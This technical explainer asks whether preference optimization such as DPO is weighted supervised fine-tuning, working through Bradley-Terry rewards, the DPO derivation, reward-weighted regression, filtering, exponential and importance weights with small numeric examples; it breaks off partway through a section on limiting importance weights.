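# Is preference optimization a form of weighted supervised learning?

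## What are supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimization are two ways of adjusting a large language model after pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes pre-training as the stage at which a model picks up its general knowledge of language and the world. The pre-trained model can continue almost any passage, good or bad, and fine-tuning narrows its output to the kind of response its developers want. SFT trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, making those responses more likely. Preference optimization instead uses prompts that each come with two responses and a label for which is better.

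Developers usually run SFT first and then preference optimization. Tülu 3, a model with a fully public recipe, was trained on about a million SFT examples and then about a million preference pairs, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method for the second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). Models trained with DPO or a variant include Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4.

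DPO looks a lot like supervised learning because it uses a fixed dataset and the model doesn't have to generate anything during training. So one might ask whether DPO is just SFT in which some examples count more than others.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt x, the action is the response y, and π(y | x) is the probability of y given x.

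Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can give only two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" The scattering answer is "Air scatters blue light more than red." The ocean answer is "The sky reflects the sea." Before any further training, the model gives the scattering answer 40% of the time and the ocean answer 60%. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar example to motivate their method. They argue that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it in half of its replies.

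SFT on the scattering answer minimizes this loss:

L_SFT = −log π(y | x) = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. The loss is 0.92 at a probability of 40% and 0.11 at 90%, so lowering the loss means raising the probability. Lambert notes that this is the same loss as in pre-training, except that developers mask out the prompt so that the model is trained to produce answers rather than prompts. The ocean answer doesn't appear in the formula, and its probability falls only because the two answers' probabilities have to add up to one.

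SFT trains a model to imitate everything in the dataset, including the mistakes. Filtered SFT removes the bad examples first. In the version Lambert describes as rejection sampling, the current model writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, a second model scores them, and ordinary SFT is then run on the top scorers. A simpler version uses a dataset of comparisons, keeping the better response from each pair and discarding the other. Filtering is a crude form of weighting in which responses that pass get a weight of one and the rest get zero.

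### Preference pairs and rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person can choose between the responses, but in most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training, another language model now does this. Pairs are useful partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

To get from verdicts to something a training procedure can maximize, researchers assume that each response has a reward r(x, y), a number that measures how good it is and that nobody observes directly. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects rewards to verdicts:

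P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the scattering answer has reward 2 and the ocean answer has reward 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 of 100 judgments will favor the scattering answer. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

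Bradley-Terry is a shaky assumption about how people judge. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that it isn't reasonable for data pooled from many raters, which any large dataset is, but they still adopt it for most of their analysis. For example, three groups of raters with different tastes can produce majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards fits all three preferences. The derivation of DPO below assumes Bradley-Terry.

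### Maximizing reward without going too far

Once we have rewards, the simplest aim is a policy with the highest average reward. In the example, that policy always gives the scattering answer, which seems fine. Maximizing the reward tends to go wrong with a real model, because the reward is estimated from a limited set of comparisons and is reliable only for text resembling what the judges saw. A model trained too hard to maximize it can produce repetitive or nonsensical text with a high score.

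Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose training has raised the probability of the scattering answer from 40% to 99%. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.86, while the divergence of the reference from the new policy is 2.09. The second is larger because it is an average over the reference model's answers, which often include an ocean answer that the new policy almost never gives.

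The full objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over responses from π. The number β sets the price of moving: a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. With β = 1, three policies for the sky question compare as follows.

| Policy | Chance of the scattering answer | Average reward | KL divergence from reference | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
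| Reference model | 40% | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Best trade-off | 64% | 1.64 | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| Always scattering | 100% | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

When β is high and the difference in reward is small, always giving the better answer scores worse than leaving the model unchanged, which is odd for a factual question. The best policy gives the scattering answer more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 42% of the time with β = 10, which is barely a change from the original model.

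The older way to pursue this objective, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to score highly on it, sampling new responses during training. DPO has the same objective but skips both the separate reward model and the sampling.

### The DPO loss in four steps

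**Write down the target policy.** The best trade-off in the table has an exact formula:

π_target(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. For the scattering answer the product is 0.4 × e² = 2.96, for the ocean answer it is 0.6 × e = 1.63, and Z is 4.59. The new probabilities are therefore 64% for the scattering answer and 36% for the ocean answer.

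To see why no other policy does better, write the penalty out as an average and rearrange. The objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π_target)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_target. Lambert gives the algebra line by line. The formula is not directly usable because, for a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, and estimating it takes a lot of computation.

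**Solve for the reward.** Take logarithms of both sides and move the reward to the left:

r(x, y) = β log(π_target(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

This gives 0.48 + 1.52 = 2 for the scattering answer and −0.52 + 1.52 = 1 for the ocean answer, which are the example's original rewards. So the target policy and the reference model together determine the reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

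**Substitute into Bradley-Terry.** The chance that y₁ beats y₂ is now

σ( [β log(π_target(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π_target(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) + β log Z(x)] )

**The constant cancels.** Both responses answer the same prompt, so both brackets contain the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one bracket from the other removes this term, which nobody could compute. In the example, 0.48 − (−0.52) = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73 as before. Two responses to different prompts would have different constants, which would not cancel.

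What remains is a formula for the judges' verdicts in terms of a policy. Put the model in training, π, in the place of the target, and choose its parameters to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Once the model has reached the target policy, the loss on a pair with the scattering answer as the chosen response is 0.31. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities and some subtraction. In *Lecture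 6* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert describes DPO as merging the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage into a single "supervised-style loss".

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution still allows any reward consistent with Bradley-Terry to be written as an implicit reward, if rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt count as the same. But whether DPO finds the target policy depends on the data. If the sky question appears in the dataset with a single verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, even past 64%. The minimum is at 64% only when the dataset contains the mixed verdicts that Bradley-Terry predicts, about 73 for the scattering answer to every 27 for the ocean answer.

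### Three strengths of the claim

DPO is supervised learning in the sense that it trains on labeled pairs with a standard classification loss. Swamy and colleagues describe it as, at heart, a classification problem over whole responses. The stronger claim at issue here is that DPO amounts to SFT, meaning training that raises the log-probability of individual responses, with a suitable weight on each. People who say this can mean at least three different things.

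Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT on the chosen responses and preference optimization can end at different policies. In the sky example, SFT on the scattering answer alone pushes that answer's probability toward 100%, whereas the target policy gives it 64%. To reach the target, SFT needs the right weights on the right sample of responses. Reward-weighted regression tries to supply them by giving more weight to examples with higher rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF ends at the same policy as DPO if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and the policy class contains the optimum, but their result doesn't cover SFT on the chosen responses.

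Two training methods might make the same small change to a model's parameters at every step. Swamy and colleagues show that a simplified, linear version of SPIN has the same update as SFT on average. SPIN treats a human demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. For DPO on a fixed dataset, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives an update similar in form to SFT's, with differences that include a step size that adapts to each response and can be negative. A negative step size, or weight, pushes the probability of a response down, which SFT never does directly. Whether "weighted supervised learning" should include negative weights is partly a matter of definition.

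Two methods could also produce *the same trained model in practice*, meaning that the finished models behave alike when the data are finite and training stops early. Identical updates from the same starting point would guarantee this, but a shared optimum would not, since real training runs may never reach it. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and SFT on summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, while SFT on the chosen summaries gave no significant improvement over the model it started from. That was one task in 2023, on a model tiny by current standards. Broader evidence also suggests that equality on paper may not hold in practice. RLHF and DPO share an optimum under the assumptions above, yet Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industry and open-source comparisons in which the two-stage methods consistently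 perform better.

The answer has practical consequences, most immediately for the computing resources that training requires. Filtered SFT needs one model and the standard cross-entropy loss. DPO also needs the reference model's probabilities, and running both models together doubles the memory, although developers can avoid this by computing the reference probabilities in advance. If DPO were only weighted imitation, the rejected responses would no longer be needed once the judge had picked a winner, and developers could delete them and fine-tune on the rest.

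The difference also affects what a model can learn. At its optimum, SFT makes a model reproduce the responses in its dataset in the same proportions. If the dataset's best explanation of the sky's color is "Air scatters blue light more than red," SFT has no better explanation to make more likely, however it weights the examples. A comparison also shows how a better answer differs from a worse one. By extending that difference, a model might produce an answer better than any it has seen, or it might produce the kind of text that no judge ever rated. This matters most when developers use preference data to teach honesty or restraint, because a dataset of good answers shows the model what to do but omits the answers that the judges rejected.

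## How does reward maximization become weighted supervised learning?

SFT raises the probability of responses that somebody has supplied. Reward maximization raises the average reward of responses that the model writes itself, so every change to the model also changes which responses are averaged. Despite this difference, a line of calculus turns reward maximization into a version of SFT.

### The policy gradient

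Leave out the KL penalty for now. For a single prompt, the average reward is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. Rewards don't depend on the parameters, so the gradient of J is Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π(y | x). Since ∇log π equals ∇π / π, we can replace ∇π with π ∇log π:

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E_π[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

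This is the policy gradient. Ronald Williams's 1992 algorithm, REINFORCE, estimates it by averaging over responses sampled from the model. ∇log π(y | x) is also the direction of an SFT step on y, so a step of reinforcement learning is an SFT step on the model's own samples, each weighted by its reward.

What happens if every response has the same reward, say 1? Then no policy beats any other, and training should do nothing. The formula agrees:

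E_π[∇log π(y | x)] = Σ_y π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so their sum has no gradient. SFT on a model's own samples, all weighted equally, therefore has no effect on average. It follows that subtracting a constant b, the baseline, from every reward leaves the average update as it was:

E_π[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y | x)] = E_π[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

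Answers with rewards below b have negative weights. In the sky question, with rewards of 2 for the scattering answer and 1 for the ocean answer, suppose the model now starts at 50/50 and has a single parameter θ, so that the scattering answer has probability p = σ(θ). An SFT step on the scattering answer raises θ by 1 − p, and one on the ocean answer lowers it by p, so both steps have size 0.5 at the start.

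| Baseline | Weight on ocean | Weight on scattering | Push from an ocean sample | Push from a scattering sample | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |

The model only imitates the good answer with a baseline of 1 and only trains against the bad one with a baseline of 2, but the average update is the same. So as long as the samples are fresh, the sign of a weight means nothing by itself. The baseline does change the noise. At 1.5, the average reward, every sample produces the same update. With no baseline, an ocean sample moves θ the wrong way, and only the scattering samples make up for it.

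The KL penalty fits the same mold. Adding it back changes the gradient to

E_π[ (r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))) ∇log π(y | x) ]

(Differentiating the logarithm produces one more term, which averages to zero by the identity above.) The quantity subtracted from the reward is the implicit reward from the DPO derivation, so each sample's weight is its true reward minus its implicit reward. At the target policy, this difference is β log Z(x), which is the same for every response. Equal weights have no effect on average, so training stops there.

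### Fixed data

Sampling new responses at every step takes a lot of compute, and preference datasets are usually collected in advance from some policy μ. Once the model π has moved away from μ, the average of ∇log π over the data is no longer zero. This average is the SFT direction, which points back toward μ.

Subtracting a baseline now changes what the model learns. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that a positive baseline adds a push away from the data-generating policy and a negative one adds a pull toward it. In the sky example, suppose the data stay half scattering and half ocean throughout. Three pairs of weights that gave the same algorithm on fresh samples now give different results. With weights of 2 and 1, training stops when the scattering answer's probability reaches 66.7%, because the pushes from the two answers balance there.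 With weights of 1 and 0, that probability heads for 100%. With weights of +0.5 and −0.5, it also heads for 100%, but the push on θ stays at 0.25 however rare the ocean answer becomes, so θ grows and the ocean answer's log-probability falls without limit.

Le Roux and colleagues attribute the runaway case to the loss, which has no lower bound once some weights are negative. The report covers signed weights on fixed data later, because DPO has them. The methods below avoid an unbounded loss by keeping every weight at zero or above.

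### The lower bound

There is an exact way to write the average reward in terms of fixed data. Multiply each reward by the importance weight π/μ, the ratio of the response's probability under the model to its probability under the policy that produced it:

J(π) = E_μ[ (π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) r(x, y) ]

This requires μ to give some probability to every response that π might produce. The ratio can become enormous for long responses, and the older literature gets rid of it with an inequality, x ≥ 1 + log x, which holds for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Put the importance weight in place of x and assume that no reward is negative:

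J(π) ≥ E_μ[ r(x, y) (1 + log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x))) ] = E_μ[ r(x, y) log π(y | x) ] + constant

The constant contains every term that doesn't involve π. The rest is the SFT objective with each example weighted by its reward, and maximizing it is reward-weighted regression.

The lower bound equals J at π = μ, where training starts, so any change to π that raises the bound from there raises J, the true average reward, by at least as much. The bound and J also have the same gradient at that point, so the first small step of reward-weighted regression is a policy gradient step.

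The guarantee weakens as the model moves away from its starting point. In the sky example, the average reward and the bound both start at 1.5. When the probability of the scattering answer reaches 66.7%, the average reward is 1.67 and the bound peaks at 1.58. At 90%, the average reward is 1.90 and the bound is 1.28. At 100%, the average reward is 2 and the bound is minus infinity. A model trained on the bound therefore stops at two thirds, although the average reward would keep rising past that point.

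This way of thinking predates language models by decades. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) gives conditions under which a procedure that Hinton proposed in 1989 is guaranteed to increase the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot. The proof maps the procedure to expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting the data and refitting the model. The name "reward-weighted regression" comes from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) trained a simulated arm with three joints. After about two hours of real-time training, it traced a figure eight with motor commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A year later, Kober and Peters extended the bound from single actions to whole sequences in *Policy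 Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*. Their real robot arm learned the ball-in-a-cup game by copying a human demonstration and then improving on it through weighted refits. Both robotics papers bound the logarithm of the average reward, using Jensen's inequality instead of x ≥ 1 + log x, but arrive at the same kind of weighted regression.

Rewards used as weights must not be negative. Peters and Schaal suggest shifting and rescaling rewards that have known limits, and passing the others through a nonlinear function such as an exponential. The choice of transformation affects how much the model learns. If we add 100 to both rewards in the sky example, one round of reward-weighted regression ends at 102/203, or 50.2%, which is hardly any learning. Yet the two pairs of rewards are equivalent under Bradley-Terry, so weighting by the raw reward has no definite meaning.

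One way to avoid stopping early is to repeat the procedure with fresh samples. Nicolas Le Roux's *Efficient iterative policy optimization* (2016) describes rebuilding the bound around the latest policy after each optimization, so that the bound is tight again. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) gives the exact solution of each round, in which an action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its expected return (its average total reward). For the sky question, the odds in favor of the scattering answer double each round.

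### Filtering as a 0/1 reward

Let a response earn 1 if it passes a quality test and 0 if it fails. The failures drop out of the weighted average, and what is left is

E_μ[ r(x, y) log π(y | x) ] = c · E_passed[ log π(y | x) ]

where c is the share of responses that pass. The right-hand side is the objective of filtered SFT. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, draw the conclusion in their title: someone who fine-tunes on filtered data is maximizing a lower bound on the pass rate. They also cover graded data. If the dataset contains an extra copy of a response for each quality threshold that it clears, plain SFT on the enlarged dataset behaves like reward-weighted regression.

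The looseness of the bound may do no harm if every response either always passes or always fails. A flexible enough model trained on the passing responses then gives only passing responses, and reinforcement learning could not improve on a pass rate of 100%. The looseness can do harm when verdicts are random. Qin and Springenberg use the example of a slot machine with two arms, where the right arm always pays and the left arm pays half the time. If a player pulls both equally often and only the winning pulls are kept, the dataset has two right pulls for every left one. SFT on that dataset gives a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of its games, while always pulling right would win all of them.

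Qin and Springenberg put this down to the deleted failures. From the surviving pulls alone, nobody can tell whether the left arm works rarely or the player merely tried it rarely. Verdicts on text are much more like the slot machine than like a right-or-wrong test, since Bradley-Terry itself has 27 of 100 judges preferring the ocean answer. (Importance weights repair the slot-machine example, as the next section explains.)

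In practice, filtering achieves much of the improvement over plain imitation that reinforcement learning does. Qin and Springenberg compare methods on standard simulated robots, using datasets that mix good and bad attempts. For the one-legged hopper, imitating every attempt scores 18.1, imitating the best 10% scores 75.9, and adding quality grades raises the score to 84.9. The best dedicated reinforcement learning method in the comparison scores 95.0. For the half-cheetah, filtering makes little difference, raising the score from 36.6 to 40.6, while the best method scores 45.5.

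Language model researchers mostly came to filtering through practice, by running repeated cycles of rejection sampling. STaR (2022) kept chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. In 2023, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) kept the highest-scoring of several samples, while ReST kept samples that scored above a threshold and raised it during training. Le Roux and colleagues classify STaR, ReST and its successor ReST-EM as reward-weighted SFT, and Qin and Springenberg describe the ReST family as repeatedly maximizing the bound above.

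Best-of-n distillation is another example. It trains a model to produce in one attempt the best of n responses it would otherwise have to sample. The implied weight on a response depends on how its reward ranks among those of the model's other responses, not on the size of the reward. If the model starts out giving the scattering and ocean answers equally often and n = 2, the scattering answer wins unless both samples are ocean answers, so its share rises to 75%.

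### Exponential weights

None of the weights so far comes from the KL-penalized objective that DPO and RLHF share. To get those, start from the solution. The target policy is π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, and the aim is to train the model to match it. One measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence of the target from the model:

D(π_target ‖ π) = E_target[ log π_target(y | x) ] − E_target[ log π(y | x) ]

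The first term doesn't depend on the model. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the second average, which is just SFT on samples from the target policy. Nobody can sample from the target directly, but everyone can sample from the reference model and correct for the difference by weighting each sample with the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio is already known from the formula for the target:

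E_target[ log π(y | x) ] = E_ref[ (exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)) · log π(y | x) ]

So SFT on the reference model's responses, with weights proportional to exp(r/β), produces the policy that maximizes KL-penalized reward. This requires a model that can represent that policy, enough samples, and responses drawn from the reference model. If the responses come from some other policy μ, the same weights produce a policy proportional to μ · exp(r/β), which may be very different.

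The parameter β now controls how much the weights differ. A very large β makes them nearly equal, while at β = 0.1 a response with a reward 1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. The weights are always positive, so training never directly lowers the probability of a response, even a terrible one.

Any set of positive weights w can be written in the exponential form exp(r/β) by defining the reward r as β log w. Reward-weighted regression with raw rewards is therefore the exponential method applied to β times the logarithm of the reward. Filtering corresponds to giving failed responses a reward of negative infinity and all passing responses the same finite reward. Every form of positively weighted SFT on the reference model's samples thus aims at the optimum of some KL-penalized reward, though that may not be the reward the developers intended.

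In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived a version of this for control problems. They looked for the policy that most improves on the one that collected the data while staying within a fixed KL divergence of it, then fitted a neural network to the solution. Because they maximize improvement, their weights are exp((r − V)/β), where V is the expected return from the current state and r − V is the advantage.

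For a single prompt, the baseline V multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. V matters because one network has to handle all prompts. Suppose the two answers to an easy question have rewards 6 and 5, and the two answers to a hard question have rewards 2 and 1. With β = 1 and no baseline, the easy question gets about 55 times as much weight as the hard one, even though the rewards differ by 1 in both cases. Dividing by Z(x) would remove this imbalance. Peng and colleagues leave Z(x) out of their weights, but the baseline has roughly the same effect.

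On a simulated four-legged walker, reward-weighted regression scored 181 and the advantage-weighted version scored 5,067. On a two-legged walker, the scores were 406 and 5,813, and the advantage-weighted version matched soft actor-critic, a much more complicated algorithm. On the humanoid, the hardest task, soft actor-critic stayed well ahead, at 8,048 to 4,996. The baseline explains only part of the gain over reward-weighted regression. Peng and colleagues also reused data from earlier rounds, and removing either change lowered performance. They also had to cap the weights, because the exponential occasionally produced one so large that it ruined the training step.

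### The weightings side by side

Here is how each scheme changes the model's answers to the sky question, starting from a 50/50 split. In each round, the current model writes a large number of answers, and weighted SFT runs on them until it converges.

| Weighting | Weights in round one (ocean, scattering) | Scattering after round one | After round two | After round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the reward | 1, 2 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 88.9% |
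| Exponential, β = 1 | 2.72, 7.39 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
| Best of two | 0.5, 1.5 | 75.0% | 93.8% | 99.6% |

Linear weights depend on the ratio of the two rewards, exponential weights depend on their difference, and best-of-two weights depend only on which reward is higher. Only differences between Bradley-Terry rewards are meaningful, which is a good reason to prefer exponential weights when the rewards come from comparisons.

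With exponential weights and β = 1, the first round already reaches the target policy. A second round uses the new model as its reference, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the model near the original. Two rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.5. Repeating the cycle therefore gradually removes the KL penalty, even if developers don't intend it to.

Now suppose that Bradley-Terry judges replace the perfect scorer, and that we run SFT on the winners of pairs with one answer of each kind. The scattering answer wins 73.1% of those pairs, so the trained model gives it 73.1% of the time. This matches the target policy from the exponential weights, but only because the reference model gave the two answers equally often. If it had given the scattering answer only 10% of the time, that answer would still make up 73.1% of the winners, while the target policy at β = 1 would give it 23.2%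 of the time. Each pair has one answer of each kind, so the mix of winners doesn't depend on how common each answer was in the reference model.

### Two directions of KL divergence

Exponentially weighted regression and reinforcement learning have the same target policy but minimize different divergences from it. The penalized objective equals β log Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π_target), so reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL divergence, D(π ‖ π_target), which is an average over the model's own responses. Weighted regression minimizes the forward KL divergence, D(π_target ‖ π), which is an average over the target's responses. Weighted regression takes little compute because it can use old samples from the reference model in place of samples from the target, whereas minimizing the reverse divergence requires new samples every time the model changes.

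The two divergences lead to different compromises when the model can't match the target policy exactly. Otherwise both reach zero at the same policy, so the choice doesn't matter. Suppose people ask a small model about two species of mushroom, one edible and one poisonous, and it can't distinguish their descriptions, so it has to use the same probabilities for both. For the edible mushroom, the target policy gives 80% probability to "edible", 0.1% to "poisonous" and 19.9% to "ask an expert". For the poisonous one, the first two numbers are swapped.

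| | "Edible" | "Poisonous" | "Ask an expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (weighted regression) | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Reverse KL (reinforcement learning) | 11% | 11% | 78% |

The forward solution is the ordinary average of the two targets, because weighted SFT reproduces the proportions in its data, and the data contain confident answers of both kinds. The reverse solution is the geometric average, rescaled to add up to one. The reverse divergence heavily penalizes answers that the target almost never gives, such as calling the poisonous mushroom edible. The forward divergence instead penalizes the model for failing to cover answers that the target often gives. With the same rewards and target policy, the model trained with the forward divergence calls a poisonous mushroom edible four times as often as the model trained with the reverse divergence.

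Reverse KL doesn't always lead to cautious answers. If there is no safe middle option, it tends to concentrate on one good answer and drop the others, which reduces variety. Forward KL has the opposite weakness, and Peters and Schaal encountered a version of it in robotics. Many motor commands can produce the same hand movement, and a regression that averages over them may produce a physically invalid command. Peters and Schaal avoided this by dividing the problem into small regions where averaging is safe.

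A large language model has far more capacity than the mushroom model and can usually distinguish between prompts, so the gap should be smaller. It may not disappear, because all prompts still share the same parameters and training stops well before a perfect fit.

### A test on language models

In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the exponential weights to language models in a method called VAR (variational alignment with re-weighting). They compared VAR with DPO on Llama models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.5 to 32 billion, training on about 8,500 examples and testing on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average reward of the Llama models' responses.

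| Model | DPO from the pre-trained model | VAR from the pre-trained model | DPO after SFT | VAR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |

VAR won every comparison that started from the pre-trained model. But developers normally run DPO after SFT, and in that setting VAR and DPO scored about the same at 3B and 8B. The reward model that scored these responses also supplied VAR's training weights, which favors VAR. GPT-4's judgments are more persuasive because they are independent, and they mostly matched the reward model's. When training started from the instruction-tuned 8B model, VAR's responses beat the dataset's chosen ones 71% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO's. DPO did slightly better on one general conversation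 benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, and VAR did better on another, Arena-Hard.

VAR also did well against Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples new responses during training. VAR scored 67.3 to GRPO's 68.2 on a 3B Qwen model, and 61.5 to GRPO's 60.3 on a 3B Llama model. An epoch took about 40 minutes with VAR and about three hours with GRPO.

It is much less clear whether the exponential weights are responsible for the good results. The derivation needs responses sampled from the reference model, but Du and colleagues train on existing datasets. It also needs Z(x), which they estimate for each prompt from the eight responses in a training batch, weighting each response by its probability as a reply to that prompt. Seven of the eight answer other prompts. If those seven are very improbable as replies, which seems likely when the prompts are unrelated,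 the estimate contains little besides the prompt's own response. The factor exp(r/β) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving a weight that doesn't depend on the reward. Du and colleagues also tried a more faithful estimate, sampling extra responses from the reference model for each prompt, and the average benchmark score hardly changed, from 68.4 to 68.3.

Unlike DPO, VAR needs a reward model to score every response. Du and colleagues avoided the training half of their main test dataset because the reward models sometimes scored the rejected response above the chosen one. In the benchmark experiment, VAR trained on the best of four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, so even without the weights it would have been SFT on filtered data. It raised a 7B Qwen model's average from 61.8 to 68.4, while DPO, trained on the best and worst responses, lowered it to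 57.4. The performance tables don't include plain SFT on the same responses, so VAR's gain can't be divided between the effect of the weights and the effect of imitating good answers.

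## What does importance weighting change?

The weights discussed so far depend on how good a response is, so they stay fixed throughout training. But the lower bound behind reward-weighted regression and filtered SFT loosens as the model moves away from μ, the policy that produced the data. Importance weighting recomputes the weights as the model changes.

### A bound that moves with the model

The looseness comes from putting π/μ into the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, which is exact only at x = 1. Qin and Springenberg bring in an extra policy, q, and split the ratio into two factors:

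π/μ = (q/μ) · (π/q)

Applying the inequality to π/q alone gives

J(π) ≥ E_μ[ (q/μ) · r · (1 + log(π/q)) ] = E_μ[ (q/μ) · r · log π ] + constant

This is SFT again, with each example's reward multiplied by the importance weight q/μ. If q is a recent copy of the model, π/q stays near 1 and the bound stays close to the true average reward. Training holds the copy fixed for a while and then replaces it with the current model.

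Suppose the data for the sky question stay half scattering answers and half ocean answers, with rewards of 2 and 1 respectively, and the model fully fits the weighted data before each refresh.

| Scattering answer under the copy | Weight on ocean | Weight on scattering | Scattering answer after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 4/5 |
| 4/5 | 2/5 | 16/5 | 8/9 |

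Plain reward-weighted regression would return 2/3 every time. The importance weights give the same sequence as repeated rounds of sampling, without drawing new samples. When the scattering answer reaches 80%, the average reward is 1.80, the original bound is 1.51 and the refreshed bound is 1.74. If the copy is refreshed after every small step, the update is exactly the policy gradient, computed from old data. There is no KL penalty here, so the model moves toward 100% rather than the target policy's 64%.

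The same thing happens with the slot machine, whose right arm always pays and whose left arm pays half the time. Importance weights raise the model's share of right-arm pulls from 2/3 to 4/5 and then to 8/9, and its win rate from 83% to 90% and then to 94%. Filtering discarded the information about how often each arm failed, and μ restores it.

So the repair depends on how accurately we know μ. Suppose the player pulled the left arm 80% of the time. The left arm now has twice as many wins as the right. With the correct μ, the model's share of left pulls goes from 2/3 to 1/2 to 1/3 and on toward zero. If we wrongly assume that the player pulled both arms equally, the share goes from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9, and the model ends up always pulling the worse arm.

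### Why the weights need limits

The importance weight of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If a copy of the model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than μ does, the weight is 1.01^500, or about 145. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.0066. If one example in a batch of eight has a weight of 145 and the others have a weight of 1, that example has 95% of the total weight. For a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, the same 1% increase per token gives a weight of about 4 × 10²¹.

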